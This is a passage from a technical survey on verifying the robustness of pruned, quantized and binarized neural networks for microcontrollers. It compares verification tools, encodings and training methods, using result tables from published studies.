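All three tools solved more problems on the smaller network with 75% of its neurons removed than with 90% of its weights removed, even though the neuron-pruned version has nearly twice as many weights. This may be because the neuron-pruned problems had less than a quarter as many integer variables as the weight-pruned ones, according to MIPVerify's solver logs. Weight pruning helps more than neuron pruning when the verifier only propagates bounds, which mostly involves multiplying by weights. In that mode, ERAN's average time on the smaller digit network fell from 2.1 seconds to 0.2 with weight pruning and 0.4 with neuron pruning.

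A verifier can solve more problems after pruning without the network being more robust. The smaller digit network withstood a simple gradient attack on 32% of images before pruning, 35% after losing 90% of its weights and only 17% after losing 75% of its neurons. Pruning neurons made robustness easier to prove or disprove, but the result was more often that the network was not robust.

Sparse matrices also caused numerical errors. Marabou sometimes stopped immediately and reported that no counterexample existed, which a user could easily mistake for a proof. Guidotti and colleagues counted these cases as timeouts.

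A verifier can also remove neurons from its own encoding without changing the deployed network. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer et al., 2026) does this for semidefinite programming, another kind of relaxation, by removing neurons that are always on within the perturbation region. This cut computing time by more than half for one of its methods, and by more than 40% or 60% for two others when enough neurons were stable. The bounds became somewhat looser, but less so when more neurons were stable.

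Removing whole neurons from the deployed network usually reduces accuracy more than removing scattered weights. *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* (2026) discusses theoretical evidence for this in networks with random weights, where neuron pruning appears to be inherently less expressive. A pruned network can also be easy to search but too inaccurate to use. In *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025), searching a pruned copy of a network usually produced adversarial inputs faster than searching the original, even when the copy's accuracy was close to random guessing.

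### Pruning with a stability penalty

*Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested nine pruning methods on a seven-layer convolutional network. The network's layer sizes add up to about 670,000 parameters, so it would fit in the Cortex-M7's flash at 8 bits per parameter.

Their own method adds a penalty called NRSLoss to the training loss. It adapts the ReLU-stability penalty described earlier to networks with batch normalisation, by dividing l·u by γ²:

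−tanh(1 + l·u/γ²).

As before, l and u are the bounds on the ReLU's input, and γ is the scaling factor of its channel. For an unstable neuron with l = −2 and u = 2, the penalty is about +1.0 if γ = 1, zero if γ = 2 and −0.6 if γ = 4. A large γ indicates an important channel, so the penalty concentrates on unstable neurons in unimportant channels. Li and colleagues also stop the penalty from changing γ directly, because the original version disturbed the normalisation layers and hurt training.

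They combine this with iterative magnitude pruning. After each training run, they remove the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their initial values and train again. Sixteen rounds leave about 3% of the weights. The results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 include networks with adversarial training and networks with certified training:

| Training | Pruning | Share left | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
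|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | none | 100% | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% |
| Adversarial | weights, with NRSLoss | 3% | 60.7% | 51.0% | 25.0% |
| Adversarial | channels | 35% | 56.9% | 49.6% | 26.0% |
| Certified | none | 100% | 54.1% | – | 43.0% |
| Certified | weights | 13% | 61.0% | – | 50.1% |
| Certified | weights, with NRSLoss | 21% | 62.2% | – | 51.2% |
| Certified | channels | 79% | 59.2% | – | 47.5% |

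With adversarial training, pruning reduced accuracy under attack by about 18 points and raised certified accuracy by more than 23. The network had probably become less robust, but the verifier could prove robustness for a much larger share of the images on which the network was still robust. With certified training, pruning raised both clean and certified accuracy. Verification took less than seven seconds per image on average, with a limit of 300 seconds, so few images can have timed out even before pruning. Most of the gain in certified accuracy is therefore probably a real increase in robustness.

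NRSLoss added only 1.1 points to plain weight pruning. The verifier checked 200 test images, so this difference is about two images, although the figures for certified training are averages over five runs. Li and colleagues also verified the network from every pruning round on the same 200 images and reported the best one, which inflates all the pruned results.

The best sparsity depended on the radius and the dataset. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best NRSLoss network kept 51% of its weights, and certified accuracy rose only from 29.3% to 31.5%. On clothing images at ε = 0.1, the best network kept 5%. These percentages overstate the compression because the weight-pruning methods did not prune the fully connected layers. The network still has about 45% of all its weights when it keeps 21% of its convolutional weights.

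Retraining also seems to matter. In a separate experiment on photographs of house numbers, Li and colleagues removed the smallest weights in a single step and then fine-tuned the network. Certified accuracy was 49.0% before pruning, 49.5% with 10% of the weights left and 45.6% with 5%.

### Replacing ReLUs with linear functions

Neurons are hard for a verifier to handle because they are non-linear, so making some of them linear is an alternative to deleting them. Chen and colleagues' method, linearity grafting, replaces selected ReLUs with functions a·z + b, where z is the neuron's input and a and b are learned separately for each neuron. The linear neurons need no relaxation or case split. The network stays the same size, and training is slightly slower because the software has to track which neurons are linear.

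The method starts from an adversarially trained network. It ranks neurons by how many images make them unstable and by how strongly they affect the output, then replaces those that are often unstable but matter little. Fine-tuning adjusts a, b and the network's weights together. The table gives certified accuracy on 1,000 test images, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Network and ε | No ReLUs replaced | 30% | 50% | 80% |
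|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 7 layers, 0.1 | 0.1% (99.3%) | 59.4% (99.1%) | 82.3% (98.7%) | 82.4% (98.6%) |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers, 2/255 | 37.4% (80.0%) | 49.0% (77.1%) | 50.4% (74.1%) | 44.4% (61.2%) |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, 2/255 | 1.3% (84.9%) | 27.3% (72.0%) | 39.1% (62.2%) | 41.0% (55.2%) |

On the four-layer network, the benefit peaked at around 50% grafting. Up to that point, accuracy under attack fell by less than four points while certified accuracy rose by 13, so grafting mainly made existing robustness easier to prove. At 80%, the network withstood the attack on only 48.3% of images, fewer than were certified at 50%.

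Pruning a neuron is the special case of grafting where a = b = 0. When Chen and colleagues set the same selection of neurons to zero instead of learning a line for each, the four-layer network reached 48.4% certified accuracy, only two points below full grafting. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing the right neurons. Pruning is useful to an embedded engineer because software can skip a neuron that always outputs zero, but it would not shrink the model file much, because a convolutional layer uses the same weights at many positions.

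Han and Kim (2025) repeated the method in *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* and got lower certified accuracy: 48.1% on the four-layer network and 35.3% on the seven-layer one. On a network with 17 million parameters, they got 9.4%, compared with 28.3% in the original work with half the ReLUs replaced. Their clean accuracy on that network was 16 points higher, so the two versions differ in their trade-off between clean and certified accuracy.

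Han and Kim's own version chooses unstable neurons with wide ranges and large weights into the next layer, because relaxing those neurons adds the most error. It raised certified accuracy to 51.6% on the four-layer network and 32.3% on the largest, but did worse than the original method on digits.

### Sparse weights from a linear program

Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, start from a trained network and search for a sparser one that behaves the same way on a validation set. Ideally, the search would minimise the number of non-zero weights, but that problem is very hard to solve. They minimise the sum of the absolute values of the weights and biases instead, one layer at a time, under three conditions for every validation image:

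- Every ReLU in this layer and the later ones stays on if it was on, and off if it was off.
- No output of the layer changes by more than a tolerance τ.
- The network still predicts the correct class, if required by a set margin.

With the on/off states fixed, all of these conditions are linear, so an ordinary linear-programming solver can handle each layer.

Even with τ = 0, the solver can still change some weights. For example, digit images have black borders, and a weight attached to a pixel that is black in every validation image does not affect any of the conditions. The solver sets that weight to zero. An attacker could have brightened that pixel, so removing the weight can make the network more robust as well as sparser.

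Baninajjar and colleagues tested fully connected digit classifiers on 200 images. The table shows the share that ERAN proved robust before and after the optimisation with τ = 0:

| Hidden layers | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 50 neurons | 90.5% → 92.5% | 68.5% → 85.5% | 22.5% → 75.5% | 1% → 32% |
| 5 × 100 neurons | 75.5% → 92% | 13.5% → 74.5% | 0.5% → 38% | 0% → 2% |
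| 8 × 200 neurons | 22.5% → 80% | 0.5% → 22% | 0% → 3% | 0% → 0.5% |

The paper's headline figure of 76 times more proofs comes from the middle row at ε = 0.03, where the number of proved images rose from 1 to 76. At τ = 0, clean accuracy stayed close to that of the original network. A larger τ allows sparser weights but can reduce accuracy. On a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, accuracy was above 90% with τ up to 0.1 and fell to 80% at τ = 0.3. Baninajjar and colleagues attribute the drop to having too few validation images for a network of that size. They also applied the method to small medical classifiers for seizures and irregular heartbeats.

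They then used Marabou, a complete verifier, to check the smallest network, which has about 42,000 parameters. With 200 images and nine rival classes for each, there were 1,800 cases:

| | Proved robust | Not robust | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 41 | 805 | 954 |
| Optimised network | 1,237 | 275 | 288 |

Pruning had both effects here. Timeouts fell by more than two thirds, so the optimised network was easier to verify. It was also more robust. Even if all 954 timeouts on the original network were robust cases, that network would have only 995 robust cases in total, fewer than the 1,237 proved for the optimised one.

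Deleting small weights alone did not have this effect. Baninajjar and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the weights from a network with seven layers of 200 neurons. None of the nine pruned versions they tested was easier to prove robust than the original. Guidotti and colleagues did find a benefit after removing 90% of the weights, but they used smaller networks and counted counterexamples as well as proofs.

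### Starting from certified training

The large gains in this section come mostly from networks that had ordinary or adversarial training, so verifiers could prove little about them to begin with. Chen and colleagues found that grafting an adversarially trained network gave about three points more certified accuracy than an older certified-training method. Han and Kim repeated the comparison with newer methods, on the four-layer CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255:

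| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Kim's grafting | 73.2% | 51.6% | 39 minutes |
| IBP | 61.5% | 49.5% | 77 minutes |
| MTL-IBP | 71.5% | 57.0% | 183 minutes |
| CTBench, a library of tuned certified-training methods | 71.0% | 58.3% | 184 minutes |

The best certified training beat grafting by almost seven points and lost about two points of clean accuracy, but it took nearly five times as long.

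Li and colleagues pruned networks that already had certified training and still gained eight points, but their unpruned network was a weak starting point, with a certified accuracy of only 43.0%. Xu and Singh report that existing certified networks lose both clean and certified accuracy under compression. Pruning a stronger certified network may therefore save memory but lose some certificates.

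## Proofs for quantized and binarized networks

The proofs described so far treat a network's weights as real numbers, but microcontrollers usually run integer versions, which need proofs of their own.

### How an integer network computes

The quantization scheme described earlier only scales and rounds each number. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, write a more general scheme, which turns a real number v into an integer q, as

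q = clip(round(v/s) + z) and v ≈ s(q − z).

The scale s is the size of one step, and the zero-point z is the integer that represents zero. Clipping replaces any value outside the range with the nearest endpoint. Signed 8-bit integers with s = 1/64 and z = 0 cover −2 to about 1.98, so a weight of 3 becomes 127, which represents about 1.98.

Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2019), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, use steps of 2^−F, where F is the number of fractional bits. A neuron with integer inputs x, weights w and bias b then outputs

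clip(b + ⌊(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)/2^F⌋).

The processor adds up the products in a wide register, the accumulator. Each factor has F fractional bits and each product has 2F, so the processor shifts the sum F bits to the right, which divides it by 2^F and drops the remainder. It then adds the bias and clips the result between zero and a fixed cap. Clipping at zero applies the ReLU, and the cap keeps the result small enough to fit in its word.

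The product of two 8-bit numbers needs up to 16 bits, and adding 64 such products can take 6 more, so a 22-bit accumulator is wide enough. Programs usually use 32-bit registers, according to Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*.

Small choices in this procedure change the function. The product 22 × 61 is 1,342, and with F = 6 it is divided by 64, which gives 20.97. Giacobbe and colleagues truncate, which gives 20, while Debbas and colleagues round to the nearest integer, which gives 21.

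### Why a proof for real weights does not carry over

Suppose a network's margin is 0.35x₁ − 0.30x₂, the input is (1, 1) and ε = 0.05. The margin is smallest at (0.95, 1.05), where it is 0.3325 − 0.315 = 0.0175, so the network is robust. Rounding the weights to the nearest multiple of 0.25 changes the margin to 0.25x₁ − 0.25x₂, and its smallest value is 0.25 × (0.95 − 1.05) = −0.025. The rounded network isn't robust, although the certificate for the original was correct.

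Rounding can also have the opposite effect. With weights of 0.40 and 0.37, the smallest margin is −0.0085. Rounding the weights to the nearest multiple of 0.25 changes them to 0.50 and 0.25 and raises the smallest margin to 0.2125.

Smaller steps bring the weights closer to their real values, but the margin can cross zero several times on the way. The table gives the smallest margin for both pairs of weights, with the inputs left exact:

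| Fractional bits | Step | Weights 0.35 and 0.30 | Weights 0.40 and 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.0500 | −0.0500 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.0250 | +0.2125 |
| 3 | 0.125 | +0.0938 | −0.0375 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | +0.0281 | −0.0375 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | −0.0016 | −0.0078 |
| 6 | 0.015625 | +0.0148 | −0.0078 |
| real numbers | – | +0.0175 | −0.0085 |

The first network is robust with three or four fractional bits, but not with five.

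Quantizing the inputs can be enough to break a property. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (Sena, Song and colleagues, 2021) uses the network max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂) + max(0, x₁ + 4x₂), whose output must stay at or above 2.7. At (0.749, 0.498), the output is 2.745 in real arithmetic. With six fractional bits, truncating the inputs to 47/64 and 31/64 lowers the output to about 2.69, which violates the property. Rounding the inputs to the nearest step instead would give 0.75 and 0.5, and an output of 2.75, which satisfies the property.

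### Robustness at 6 to 10 bits

Giacobbe and colleagues measured these effects on a classifier for handwritten digits. It has 96 hidden neurons (their count of 890 includes 784 inputs and 10 outputs) and 52,650 parameters, which would take up about 53 KB at 8 bits each. They trained it in floating point and then quantized it to several precisions. They let each pixel change by one brightness level for the first 200 test images and by two levels for the next 100.

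They verified the real-valued network with Reluplex and the quantized ones with Boolector, a solver for formulas about machine words. At least one run exceeded 24 hours on 56 of the 300 images, which leaves 244 for the comparison:

| Bits | Robust in both versions | Only the real version robust | Only the quantized version robust | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
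| 6 | 66.4% | 25.0% | 3.3% | 73.4% | 69.7% | 18 min |
| 7 | 84.8% | 6.6% | 1.6% | 91.8% | 86.5% | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | 88.5% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 92.2% | 88.9% | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | 91.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 94.3% | 91.4% | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | 91.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 95.5% | 91.4% | 8 h 58 min |

At 8 bits, the real-valued proof did not hold for the deployed network on 7 of the 244 images. At 9 and 10 bits, the real-valued and quantized versions have the same certified accuracy, 91.4%, but one image is certified only for the real-valued version and another only for the quantized version.

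Most of the loss at low precision comes from misclassification. At every precision, 94% to 97% of the correctly classified images were also robust.

Giacobbe and colleagues also found that adding bits does not consistently make a network more or less vulnerable to a particular attack. The floating-point and 8-bit networks classified one altered digit as a 0, while the 7-bit and 9-bit networks classified it as a 5. This inconsistency concerns single inputs, since average robustness never fell as the number of bits rose from 6 to 10. Most certificates for an 8-bit network will probably still hold at 9 bits, but an engineer can't assume that any particular one does.

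They found similar differences on smaller networks. A controller that balances a pole on a cart, with 4 inputs and 48 hidden units, worked perfectly in simulation at 8, 9 and 10 bits, but the outputs of the 9-bit and 10-bit versions could differ from those of the 8-bit original by up to about 0.1. A network that predicts students' exam grades had nearly the same test error at every precision, but the largest possible gap between the predicted grades of two students who differ only in gender was 15 points at 10 bits and 21 points at 6 bits.

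### Encoding the network as machine words

Satisfiability (SAT) solvers work on formulas with true/false variables, like those of 3-SAT. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers extend this to other kinds of variables, including bit vectors, which are machine words of a fixed length. Giacobbe and colleagues encode each neuron with three bit-vector equations:

- a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …
- a′ = b + (a shifted right by F bits)
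- y = 0 if a′ is negative, the cap if a′ is above the cap, and a′ otherwise

Verifiers for quantized networks add constraints that keep the inputs within the perturbation radius and require another class to score higher than the original one. As in the reachability problem, any solution is a counterexample, and here it holds for the integer network itself.

Boolector timed out on every benchmark when the products were added one after another, but solved most of them when the additions were arranged as a balanced tree. Both orders give the same result. For 64 products, the first creates a chain of 63 additions, while the tree adds pairs, then pairs of pairs, and needs only six levels.

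Solving the quantized problems was still slow, taking 8,009 processor hours in total, whereas Reluplex solved most of the real-valued ones almost instantly. The median time rose by a factor of 1.5 to 5 with each extra bit. In *QNNVerifier*, Song, Manino and colleagues (2021) found that increasing the word length slows the proof only below 16 bits, and only for some properties.

Giacobbe and colleagues also tested a convolutional classifier with 2,238 neurons. They trained it to account for 6-bit rounding, which raised its clean accuracy to 98.5%, compared with 77.4% for the first classifier at 6 bits. For changes of one brightness level, Boolector proved 193 of 198 images robust, found attacks on 3 and timed out on 2. For changes of two levels, it timed out on 34 of 195 images. At 7 bits, most runs timed out.

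### The PSPACE result and its conditions

Henzinger and colleagues offered a theoretical reason for this slowness. They proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard if the specification is a bit-vector formula. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger. Since verifying real-valued ReLU networks is NP-complete, the result suggested that quantization makes verification harder.

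The proof needs very wide words because it translates formulas such as "for every a there is a b that differs from a" into networks. In this example, each word has two bits, one for each value of a. The neuron for a always outputs 01, which lists both values of a, and the neuron for b can output any two bits. The specification requires the two words to differ in every position, so the neuron for b must output 10, which gives the correct b for each value of a. A formula with 20 "for every" variables would need words of 2²⁰ bits, about a million. The problem statement stays short because the width is written as the number 1,048,576, which takes only 21 binary digits.

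Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, argue that researchers have widely misread the result. They separate networks whose weights are already quantized from problems that supply exact weights and a number format for running them:

| Problem | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Already quantized network | NP-complete | NP-complete |
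| Exact weights plus a fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights plus a floating-point format with any exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, exact class unknown |

Robustness is a linear specification because it only compares scores, so verifying it stays NP-complete in every row. For an already quantized network, a counterexample is also easy to check, because it has a limited number of bits and a computer only has to run the network on it. An 8-bit classifier on a microcontroller therefore falls under the first row, and PSPACE-hardness does not explain why Boolector took hours.

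### Three ways to shorten the formula

The same paper by Henzinger and colleagues shows that much of the delay was avoidable. It uses interval bounds on each neuron to simplify the formula before the solver starts, and adds a third simplification that depends only on the weights:

- **Removing dead branches.** If the bounds show that a neuron never reaches zero or the cap, the encoding leaves out that case.
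- **Using fewer bits.** A sum of 64 products of 6-bit numbers gets 19 bits by default. If the bounds place it between −300 and 500, 10 bits are enough.
- **Reusing multiplications.** If the formula already contains 3x, it can get 6x by shifting that result one bit to the left.

The test network was a 6-bit digit classifier with the same layer sizes as Giacobbe and colleagues' first network. The table shows the share of problems solved. Lingeling and CaDiCaL are SAT solvers that Boolector uses internally.

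| Radius in brightness levels | Earlier encoding, Lingeling | Earlier encoding, CaDiCaL | New encoding, CaDiCaL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.6% | 92.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 20.2% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 0% | 2.1% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 0% | 1.0% | 55.7% |

The median time for a solved problem fell from 8,803 seconds to 2,798 seconds with the newer SAT solver and to 5 seconds with the new encoding. On small images of clothing, which are harder to classify, the new encoding solved 41% of the problems at radius 4, while the earlier one solved none.

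Nearly all of the gain came from removing dead branches. Boolector solved 318 problems with all three techniques, 316 without the reuse of multiplications, and 315 without the shorter words. Without branch removal it solved 88, fewer than the 115 solved with the earlier encoding and the same SAT solver. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that the other two techniques link more variables, which hampers the quick search that Boolector tries first.

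Removing branches helps for the same reason that stable neurons help a real-valued verifier. A quantized neuron has two bends, at zero and at the cap, and needs no case split if its range contains neither. Rounding still turns the activation into a staircase with many flat steps, which is why linear programming works poorly on quantized networks.

### Integer programs and error bounds

An integer program can describe rounding exactly. If a is the accumulated sum and y the integer after truncation, then

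2^F·y ≤ a ≤ 2^F·y + 2^F − 1.

For a = 1,342 and F = 6, the only solution is y = 20. Clipping needs binary variables, as the ReLU does in the mixed-integer encoding of a real-valued network.

*QVIP* (2022) takes this approach and also looks for the largest radius at which an input is robust. Maximising the radius directly in the solver worked only on small networks, so the tool uses binary search, testing one radius at a time. The possible radii for quantized inputs are whole numbers, with at most 255 for an 8-bit input, so the search needs only about eight proofs.

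*Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023) compares the share of inputs proved safe before and after quantization on two fully connected and two convolutional networks. The share was higher for the real-valued versions below a certain radius and higher for the quantized versions above it, even though quantization had reduced their accuracy. Part of the difference may come from how many proofs finished in time.

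In the most recent of these works, Debbas and colleagues instead bound how far the outputs of a quantized network can be from those of the original. They enclose the possible values in zonotopes, the slanted boxes that CORA also uses. Rounding is easy to relax because the nearest integer to x always lies between x − ½ and x + ½. They treat rounding and clipping as a single step, which gives tighter bounds than relaxing one after the other.

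They tested ten of the collision-avoidance networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits, and compared their method with the bound-propagation stage of an earlier tool, QEBVerif. The figures are average widths of the bounds on the output difference, so smaller is better:

| Radius | Plain zonotopes | Zonotopes with extra constraints | QEBVerif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/256 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6/256 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
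| 13/256 | 175 | 112 | 74 |
| 26/256 | 1,108 | 706 | 435 |
| Average time | 0.002 s | 0.38 s | 0.56 s |

The constrained version gave the tightest bounds at small radii, but QEBVerif's were tighter from 13/256 upwards. At a radius of 19/256, the zonotope bounds differed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, so these large values mainly reflect the looseness of the relaxation rather than rounding errors. A bound on the error also does not prove robustness by itself, because the original network's margin must be larger than the error.

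### A binarized neuron as a counting rule

Binarization removes most of the arithmetic from the formula. In a network whose weights are +1 or −1 and whose activations are 0 or 1, a neuron outputs 1 exactly when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b ≥ 0.

An input with a weight of −1 contributes −x, which equals (1 − x) − 1. Since 1 − x is the logical opposite of x, written ¬x, each negative weight can be replaced by a negated input and a constant of −1. If m weights are negative, the condition becomes: at least m − b of the resulting true/false values are true. For example,

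x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1 ≥ 0

becomes x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2. The neuron outputs 1 when at least two of x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ are true. Logicians call such a rule a cardinality constraint.

Batch normalisation also fits this rule. Suppose it turns the weighted sum t into 0.8t − 1.1. The neuron then outputs 1 when t ≥ 1.375, which means t ≥ 2 because t is a whole number. If the device uses integer thresholds like this one in place of the real-valued constants, floating-point rounding can't affect the hidden layers.

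The whole network is now a Boolean formula. Adding constraints that allow only the permitted input changes and require a wrong output gives a formula that a SAT solver can handle directly, and again any solution is a counterexample. A model counter, a program that counts a formula's solutions, can also count the adversarial inputs.

Standard SAT solvers accept only formulas made of clauses, as in 3-SAT, though the clauses can be any length. The neuron above takes six clauses, but one with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ if written out directly. Encoders avoid this by adding helper variables, but the formula is still large. Yang, Tan and colleagues, whose solver is described below, note that a few hundred neurons can produce millions of variables and clauses.

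### Faster solvers and easier networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, avoided the translation by building the counting rule into a SAT solver. The solver keeps count of each neuron's known true and false inputs. In the example, if the output is 0 and x₃ is true, no other value in the rule can be true, so the solver immediately sets x₁ to false and x₂ to true. On binarized networks, this made the solver more than a hundred times faster.

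Jia and Rinard also trained networks that are easier to verify. Earlier methods had set small weights to zero, which left the convolutional layers much denser than the fully connected ones. Jia and Rinard instead learned a separate on/off mask for each weight, which spread the zeros more evenly. On a digit classifier, the total share of zeros rose only from 81% to 84%, but the average solving time fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds.

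A penalty on high thresholds can speed up solving, because a neuron that needs only two or three true inputs is easier to predict than one that needs half of them. On a larger digit classifier at ε = 0.3, the penalty lowered the average threshold from 148 to 2.7 and the average solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005 seconds. Clean accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.3%.

Attacks are a poor guide to the robustness of binarized networks. The step function from 0 to 1 has zero gradient almost everywhere, so attackers must substitute the gradient of a smoother function. With the usual substitute, a CIFAR-10 network trained at ε = 8/255 withstood the attack on 22.8% of images, but the solver could certify only 11.1%. A better substitute, adjusted during training, raised certified accuracy to 20.1%. Adding counterexamples from the solver to the training raised it to 22.6%.

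### Results with checkable proofs

A solver can contain bugs, and its answer of "no solution" is hard to check without a record of its reasoning. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, built a solver that writes such a record and a separate program that checks it. The checker has been formally proved correct, down to its machine code. They note that nobody has built a fully verified checker for the usual tools for real-valued networks.

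A record lists clauses, each with the earlier lines that imply it. In an example from the paper, the neuron above must output 0, and the formula also requires "x₁ or not x₂" and "x₃ or not x₁". The proof begins as follows:

1. Since the output is 0, x₁ and x₃ cannot both be true.
2. For the same reason, if x₃ is true then x₂ must be true.
3. If x₃ were true, x₁ would be false and x₂ true, which contradicts "x₁ or not x₂". So x₃ is false.
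4. It follows that x₁ is false, and then that x₂ is false.

Another constraint in the example requires an odd number of x₁, ¬x₂ and ¬x₃ to be true, but exactly two are, so the formula has no solution. The checker accepts the first two steps by counting, without translating the neuron into clauses.

The benchmark has 960 robustness problems on binarized networks of various sizes, in which an attacker may flip a limited number of input bits. Only 125 of them have no adversarial input. Within 500 seconds per stage, the tools produced these results on the 125:

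| Solver and checker | Solved | Solved and checked |
|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL, which uses clauses | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat, which uses linear constraints | 123 | 67 |
| Yang and colleagues' solver | 125 | 124 |

It was also about twice as fast as Jia and Rinard's solver on the full set. During development, the proof records exposed a bug in how the solver tracked negated inputs, which would have been hard to find with ordinary testing.

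Yang and colleagues argue that, for the many inputs that have adversarial neighbours, the number of neighbours is more informative than the fact that they exist. Their counter adds random parity constraints, each of which removes about half of the neighbours, until few enough remain to list. If 37 remain after 20 constraints, the estimate is 37 × 2²⁰, or about 39 million. With their settings, the estimate has at least an 80% probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. Unlike ordinary random sampling, this method works even when adversarial inputs are extremely rare.

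They completed and checked the count for 827 of the 960 problems, compared with 41 for an earlier tool that uses clauses. The checker confirms that the counter ran correctly, but the estimate still holds only with the stated probability.

### Accuracy lost and time gained

Jia and Rinard compared their binarized networks with real-valued ones that have the same layers. The real-valued results come from Xiao and colleagues, who trained for stable ReLUs and used a mixed-integer solver. Times are averages per image and include building the formula. Each cell gives the binarized network's result first and the real-valued network's second.

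| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | small | 97.4% / 98.7% | 89.3% / 94.3% | 0.02 s / 5.5 s |
| Digits, 0.1 | large | 97.5% / 99.0% | 91.7% / 95.6% | 0.11 s / 157 s |
| Digits, 0.3 | small | 94.3% / 97.3% | 66.4% / 80.7% | 0.01 s / 7.1 s |
| Digits, 0.3 | large | 96.4% / 97.5% | 77.6% / 59.6% | 0.12 s / 204 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | small | 46.6% / 61.1% | 26.1% / 45.9% | 0.03 s / 66 s |
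| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | large | 47.4% / 61.4% | 30.5% / 41.4% | 0.18 s / 366 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | small | 37.8% / 40.5% | 18.9% / 20.3% | 0.03 s / 61 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | large | 35.0% / 42.8% | 22.6% / 19.8% | 0.18 s / 422 s |

Proofs for the binarized networks were about 340 to 2,400 times faster, and none timed out. Jia and Rinard describe the certified accuracy as comparable in most cases. That description is fair for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but at 2/255 binarization lowered certified accuracy by 11 to 20 points and clean accuracy by about 14 points.

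In the two rows where the binarized network has the higher certified accuracy, timeouts account for some or all of the difference. The solver for the real-valued networks ran out of time on 24.1% of the digits at ε = 0.3 and on 5.4% of the CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. If all of those images were robust, the real-valued networks would be ahead in both rows.

Better training has since widened the gap. The standard CNN-7 classifiers from the 2026 competition have more than twice the large binarized network's certified accuracy at 2/255 and about 13 points more at 8/255, but they have about seven times as many parameters.

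The small CIFAR-10 network has about 215,000 weights. The binarized version also allows zero weights, so it needs two bits per weight, or about 54 KB. The real-valued version would take about 215 KB at 8 bits, so either would fit in the flash of the three-dollar Cortex-M4. However, the real-valued network's certificates in the table would not cover its 8-bit version, which an engineer would have to verify separately.

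## Training networks to stay certifiable after compression

Pruning and quantization can both cause a network to lose robustness certificates, and certified training alone does little to prevent this. It trains the network to withstand changes to the input, but does not favour weights that would keep the network robust if they were changed slightly.

Rounding changes every weight a little, and the errors add up. Suppose a neuron has 512 inputs between 0 and 1, and its weights are rounded to the nearest multiple of 1/64. Each weight moves by at most 1/128, so the neuron's sum can move by as much as 4. The errors mostly cancel, so a typical change is at most about 0.1. A change of that size is harmless if the worst-case margin is 2, but it can invalidate a certificate with a margin of 0.05.

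Pruning changes fewer weights by larger amounts. For example, the margin 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ at the input (0.1, 1), with ε = 0.1, has a minimum of 0.36, at (0, 0.9). Magnitude pruning deletes the smaller weight and leaves 0.5x₁, which falls to zero at x₁ = 0, so the certificate no longer holds. Deleting the larger weight instead leaves 0.4x₂, whose minimum is still 0.36.

### Choosing weights by a robust loss

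Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, use the robust training loss to decide which weights to remove:

1. Train the full network with a robust loss.
2. Give each weight a score, which starts out proportional to the weight itself.
3. Freeze the weights and train the scores on the same loss for 20 epochs. Each prediction uses only the weights with the largest scores, but each update changes all the scores, so a removed weight can return.
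4. Fix the selection and fine-tune the remaining weights.

The choice of starting scores affects accuracy under attack. In a large, adversarially trained classifier with 90% of its weights removed, random starting scores gave about 45% accuracy under attack, compared with 47.7% for deleting the smallest weights and 49.5% for HYDRA.

Sehwag and colleagues also pruned two CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, the older method that combines IBP with linear relaxation. They certified the results with IBP at ε = 2/255. The table gives certified accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets:

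| Network | Weights left | Smallest weights removed | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, unpruned | 210,000 | 42.0% (53.3%) | 42.0% (53.3%) |
| Small, 90% removed | 21,000 | 42.4% (53.5%) | 42.9% (53.5%) |
| Small, 95% removed | 10,500 | 40.3% (49.7%) | 40.0% (49.5%) |
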